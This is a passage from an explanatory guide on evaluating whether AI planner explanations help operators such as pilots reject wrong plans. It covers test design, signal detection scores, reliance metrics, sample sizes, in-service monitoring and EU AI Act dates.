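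*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites four studies of experts as general support for the benefits of transparency. They cover driving, nuclear plant control, ship navigation and what the paper calls soldier manoeuvring. The last is actually the 2016 NASA pilot study, which had no wrong recommendations and found no significant effect of transparency on pilots' decisions, so it does not show that transparency helped experts make better choices.

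The paper also points out that experts often do a different job from the students. Students received one proposal at a time and had to accept or reject it, as a grid operator or a pilot choosing a diversion might. Many operators instead watch a system that is already acting and step in if something looks wrong. They aren't prompted to decide, so an explanation can help them only if they notice there is a decision to make. Experiments with accept-or-reject choices probably overstate how often such an operator would catch a bad plan, whether or not the system gives reasons.

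## Testing an explanation before operators depend on it

A test can show whether a display helps operators reject bad plans only if it includes bad plans, and NASA's 2016 study included none. A designer can avoid this by first choosing which decisions the explanation should change, then building scenarios around them.

### Setting up the test

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) recommends settling an explanation's goal and audience first, then measuring what people do with it. The audience matters because an explanation that helps an engineer find a fault may be of little use to someone supervising the system. The goal should be specific enough to test. A more useful goal than "pilots will understand the planner better" is that pilots will turn down a runway the planner chose from an outdated weather report, but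 will still accept one with a 45% chance of success when nothing better exists.

The scenarios should include several kinds of right and wrong plans:

| Scenario | Right response | Information most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is right and likely to work | Accept it | Success probability |
| The plan is the best available but will probably fail | Accept it and prepare for failure | Success probabilities of this plan and the alternatives |
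| The plan relies on an outdated weather report | Reject it and choose a better runway | Reasons |
| The plan minimises landing risk when a patient urgently needs a hospital | Reject it and choose an airport near a hospital | Stated aim |
| Acting is worse than waiting | Veto the action | Chance of a good outcome with and without the action |

Before the test, outside experts should agree on the right response to each scenario, using everything the operator and the system could know. To create wrong plans for the test, the designer should feed faulty data to the real planner, so that the explanations contain the mistakes operators would see in service. A handwritten explanation could make the error too easy or too hard to spot.

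The participants should be people who would use the system at work, though studies of AI advice rarely recruit them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and seven of the 22 only simulated the AI. Students can still help a designer find confusing wording before pilots test the explanation.

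To find out which information helps, the designer has to vary the stated aim, the reasons and the success probability separately. Showing or omitting each one gives eight displays. If there are too few operators to test all eight, the designer can compare the full display with a version that leaves out one element, starting with the one that takes longest to read. The designer can also replace the reasons with an equally long text that repeats facts already on the screen. If operators do just as well with that text, the reasons themselves probably made no difference.

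Operators in the test should have the same deadlines and other tasks as in real work. If an operator runs out of time, testers should count an action the operator could have vetoed as accepted, and a recommendation as unused.

Questions about trust should wait until the end, because answering them after every plan would prompt operators to look for errors.

### Telling better judgement from more agreement

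The most important results are the hit rate and the correct rejection rate. Signal detection theory combines them into two other measures: *sensitivity*, or d′, for how well operators tell right plans from wrong ones, and *response bias*, or c, for how readily they accept plans in general. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to AI advice by treating the acceptance of correct advice as a hit and the acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. The false alarm rate is therefore 100% minus the correct rejection rate. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, the formulas are:

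d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a distance from 50% on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Operators lean toward accepting plans when c is negative and toward rejecting them when it is positive.

Here is an invented example. A new display raises the hit rate from 80% to 90%, while the correct rejection rate stays at 60%:

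- **Old display:** d′ = 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09, and c = −½ × (0.84 − 0.25) = −0.29
- **New display:** d′ = 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53, and c = −½ × (1.28 − 0.25) = −0.51

Operators have become better at telling right plans from wrong ones, but also more inclined to accept any plan. For wrong plans, the two changes cancel out, so operators reject them about as often as before. If their ability to tell the plans apart had improved by the same amount but their inclination to accept had not changed, they would have accepted 86% of the right plans and rejected 68% of the wrong ones.

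This matters most when wrong plans are rare but harmful. Suppose 20 of the system's 1,000 plans are wrong, and the penalty is 1 point for rejecting a right plan and 100 points for accepting a wrong one.

| | Right plans rejected, of 980 | Wrong plans accepted, of 20 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old display | 196 | 8 | 996 |
| New display | 98 | 8 | 898 |
| New sensitivity, old lean | 141 | 6.4 | 777 |
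| New sensitivity, cheapest lean | 373 | 2.2 | 591 |

The new display raises the share of good decisions from 80% to 89%, but eight wrong plans still go through, and they account for 800 of the remaining 898 penalty points. With the bias toward rejection that minimizes the total penalty, operators would reject more than a third of the right plans and make good decisions only 62% of the time. The total penalty would still be about a third lower than with the new display, so a designer who measured only accuracy would choose the wrong display.

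The cheapest lean depends on how common and how costly each mistake is:

c = ln[(share of wrong plans × cost of accepting one) / (share of right plans × cost of rejecting one)] / d′

In this example, the fraction is (0.02 × 100) / (0.98 × 1) = 2.04, so c = 0.71 / 1.53 = 0.46. If the penalty for accepting a wrong plan were 20 points instead of 100, the lean with the lowest average penalty would be −0.58, and the new display's −0.51 would be about right. The formulas assume that operators' impressions of right and wrong plans follow two normal curves with the same spread. Real data may not fit this assumption, so the designer should always report the two original rates as well.

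*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar problem with real participants. Adding written explanations to AI advice increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the overall gain does not show that they got better at spotting mistakes.

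### What operators would have done without the advice

A hit rate includes cases in which the operator would have chosen the same plan anyway. Many experiments therefore ask for one decision before the advice appears and another afterwards. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the definitions of two scores that Schemmer and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2023:

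- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the first decision was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share in which the final decision was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where the first decision was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the final decision was still right.

Suppose pilots first choose the wrong runway in 20 cases where the planner recommends the right one, and they switch to the right one in 15. Their relative AI reliance is 75%. In ten other cases, they first choose the right runway and the planner recommends a wrong one. They keep their choice in four, so their relative self-reliance is 40%. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) also uses a combined score, the share of correct final decisions among all initial disagreements. Here that is 19 of 30, or 63%, which doesn't show that pilots gave up a correct choice in six of those ten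 cases.

One drawback of asking for a first decision is that it makes operators think about the case before they see the plan, which could improve their judgement. It also doesn't suit an operator with ten seconds to veto an action. A designer could use this method in a separate session and rely on hit and correct rejection rates in the realistic session.

Evaluators should also publish the counts behind each score, because researchers calculate scores with the same name differently. Many define over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people accept. The formula in Raees and Papangelis' appendix divides how often people changed a correct first decision to a wrong one by how often they initially disagreed with the advice, including when the advice was right. By that formula, the over-reliance score can fall because the system gives more right advice, even if operators accept the same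 share of wrong advice as before.

### Finding out how operators reached a decision

The test should record which sources operators open before they decide, especially the one that would reveal the error. If pilots accept a bad runway without opening the outdated weather report, the display needs to give them a reason to open it. If they open the report and still accept the runway, the designer should make the report's age easier to see.

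Decision time is easy to record, but Gyevnar and Towers warn that it is very noisy and need not reflect how effective an explanation is. The designer should report decision times separately for right and wrong plans, because a display that makes operators accept wrong plans faster is no improvement. A short questionnaire and performance on the operator's other tasks are both useful measures of workload. If fuel management, for example, gets worse whenever the reasons appear, the reasons are taking too much attention.

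Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking people to pick the system's goal from a list. If the screen already states the goal, that would test little more than whether they can read. It would be better to ask what the planner would recommend if circumstances changed. For example, a pilot who knows that the planner's goal is to get a patient to a hospital quickly should expect it to recommend a different airport if the nearest trauma centre closes.

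### Why trust questionnaires are not enough

How much people say they rely on an AI system is only loosely related to how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance tended to agree with the system more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported less reliance, while those who made more use of the explanations reported more. A display that gets operators to check the evidence might therefore receive lower trust ratings.

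People can rely more on a source they trust less. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found that students trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because of social barriers to asking a person. An operator may likewise depend on a planner they distrust when no other help is available in time. Raees and Papangelis note that people may also trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice.

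Trust ratings are still worth collecting. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a three-question questionnaire detected changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicted whether people intended to rely on it. Designers could use such ratings to anticipate that operators may switch the system off, as F-16 pilots can with Auto-GCAS. However, the review concludes that a high or low score alone cannot show that someone has good judgement.

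### How much a small test can miss

Suppose a designer repeats NASA's 2016 study with 12 pilots and 36 flights each, but compares two displays and makes four of each pilot's recommendations wrong, two per display. The test produces 432 decisions, but only 24 per display involve wrong recommendations. If the pilots reject 14 of those 24, the correct rejection rate is 58%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 76%.

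Such a test could easily miss a large improvement. If the true correct rejection rate were 60% with the old display and 80% with the new one, the test would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The table shows how many wrong plans the test would need to have an 80% chance of finding one.

| True correct rejection rate, old display | True rate, new display | Wrong plans needed per display | Pilots needed, with two wrong plans per display each |
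|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92% | 24 | 12 |
| 60% | 80% | 80 | 40 |
| 60% | 70% | 356 | 178 |

These figures are rough because they treat all decisions as independent. Testing every pilot with both displays removes some of the effect of differences between pilots from the comparison, but an explanation may still help some pilots more than others.

Sensitivity scores for individual pilots would be almost meaningless in such a test, because each pilot judges only two wrong plans. A pilot who rejects both has a false alarm rate of 0%, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of cases. The pilot's rate then becomes 0.5 out of 3, or 17%. If the pilot had accepted one of the two plans, the corrected rate would be 50%. That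 one decision lowers d′ by 0.97, more than twice the difference between the two displays in the invented example. A designer should therefore use a statistical model that combines all the pilots' decisions.

Making half the plans wrong would provide more data, but operators would soon learn to expect mistakes. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people who could see the system's calculations rejected less of its wrong advice when errors were rarer. A test with many wrong plans is therefore likely to overstate how many wrong plans operators would catch in service. Recruiting more operators or holding more sessions costs more but avoids this problem.

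### Monitoring operators in service

Operators may use a system for years after a test that lasted a few days. Engineers can also use the log they keep for checking probability calibration to study how operators rely on the system, if it includes the explanation operators saw, the sources they opened and how long they took. The log should record every *override*, which is any case where the operator rejects, changes or stops a plan.

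A change in the override rate can have several causes. Suppose operators usually override 24 of 200 recommendations a month (12%). Chance alone would normally produce between about 15 and 33 overrides, so a month with eight is worth investigating. The planner may have improved, or the operators may have stopped checking it. The second explanation becomes more likely if they are also opening fewer weather reports, but operators might reasonably check less when a system has improved.

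To measure how often operators reject wrong plans, experts need to review a sample of accepted plans as well as the overridden ones. They should judge each plan by the information available at the time, without knowing what the operator did or how the case ended. This takes a lot of work when wrong plans are rare. With the new display in the invented example, operators accept 890 plans, eight of them wrong, so reviewers would have to examine about 111 accepted plans for each mistake they find. Adding wrong plans to the operators' regular simulator training takes less work and also tracks this rate.

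When the outcomes are known, a designer can also use the log to measure how much poor decisions have lost. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, subtract the total the actual decisions earned from the total the best decisions would have earned. If right decisions lose no points, the result for the new display is the 898 points in the table. The total grows with every mistake, so a designer should divide it by the number of decisions before comparing months. It also doesn't show whether operators accepted too many plans or too few, and calculating it requires an estimate of what a rejected plan would have achieved.

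Monitoring should especially cover the period after the system gets worse. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, describe a prototype that tracks people's trust while they use a chatbot. Fifteen people worked on hiring, financial or legal tasks while a hidden experimenter deliberately degraded some of the chatbot's answers. After each answer, the prototype updated its estimate of the person's trust, based mostly on whether they had accepted the answer and partly on their ratings. The estimate did not change after 16 of the 25 degradations, and this also happened with people who had relevant expertise.

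Warnings made little difference to people's trust. When the program detected too much trust, it displayed a message telling people to verify the output carefully. In 21 of the 26 steps where this was the only response, the trust estimate stayed the same. The program also sometimes had the chatbot give corrections or explanations. People's trust then usually changed, but it could rise or fall.

These results don't show how users in general behave, and Ding and colleagues did not design the study to do so. An experimenter judged how serious each degradation was, so some participants may have reasonably found the answer good enough. The study is more useful as a test of the monitoring itself, which had two revealing faults:

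- **The wrong starting point.** The chatbot's initial score came from a test of general knowledge. It was so high that every participant appeared to trust the chatbot too little before the work began.
- **The wrong moment.** The program lowered the chatbot's score before the participant had seen the bad answer, so it recorded too much trust that nobody could have avoided.

A monitor for a protective system should start with the system's record on the current task. It should compare that record with the operator's behaviour only after the operator has had a chance to notice a change.

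### What European rules require

Two articles of the EU AI Act are relevant to explanations from high-risk systems. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under *Article 14*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

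Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to dates that depend on the type of system. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises the main dates, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains the separate arrangements for aircraft and machinery.

| Where the system works | What will apply | When |
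|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | Articles 13 and 14 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products such as lifts and medical devices | Articles 13 and 14 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, including industrial robots | Equivalent requirements that the European Commission must add to the machinery rules | By 2 August 2028 |
| Civil aircraft | Aviation rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account | When the Commission adopts them |

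Not every system in these settings counts as high-risk. The new regulation defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. A program that reroutes power only to save money might fall outside this definition, unless its failure could cause harm. Systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

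The European Union Aviation Safety Agency gives more specific advice for aviation in its non-binding 2024 guidance on machine learning. The agency asks developers to work out which outputs need an explanation, and to match each explanation's detail and timing to the user's task, expertise and available time.

These rules leave most of the design open. Warning messages had little effect in the chatbot study, even though they appeared only when the program detected a problem, so a standard message may not be enough to make operators aware of over-reliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause over-reliance. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems in service, including an optional template for providers. The Act doesn't specify what share of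 wrong plans operators must catch, or how many a test should contain. The designer and the organisation using the system have to set those figures before the test, based on how serious the consequences of a wrong plan would be.
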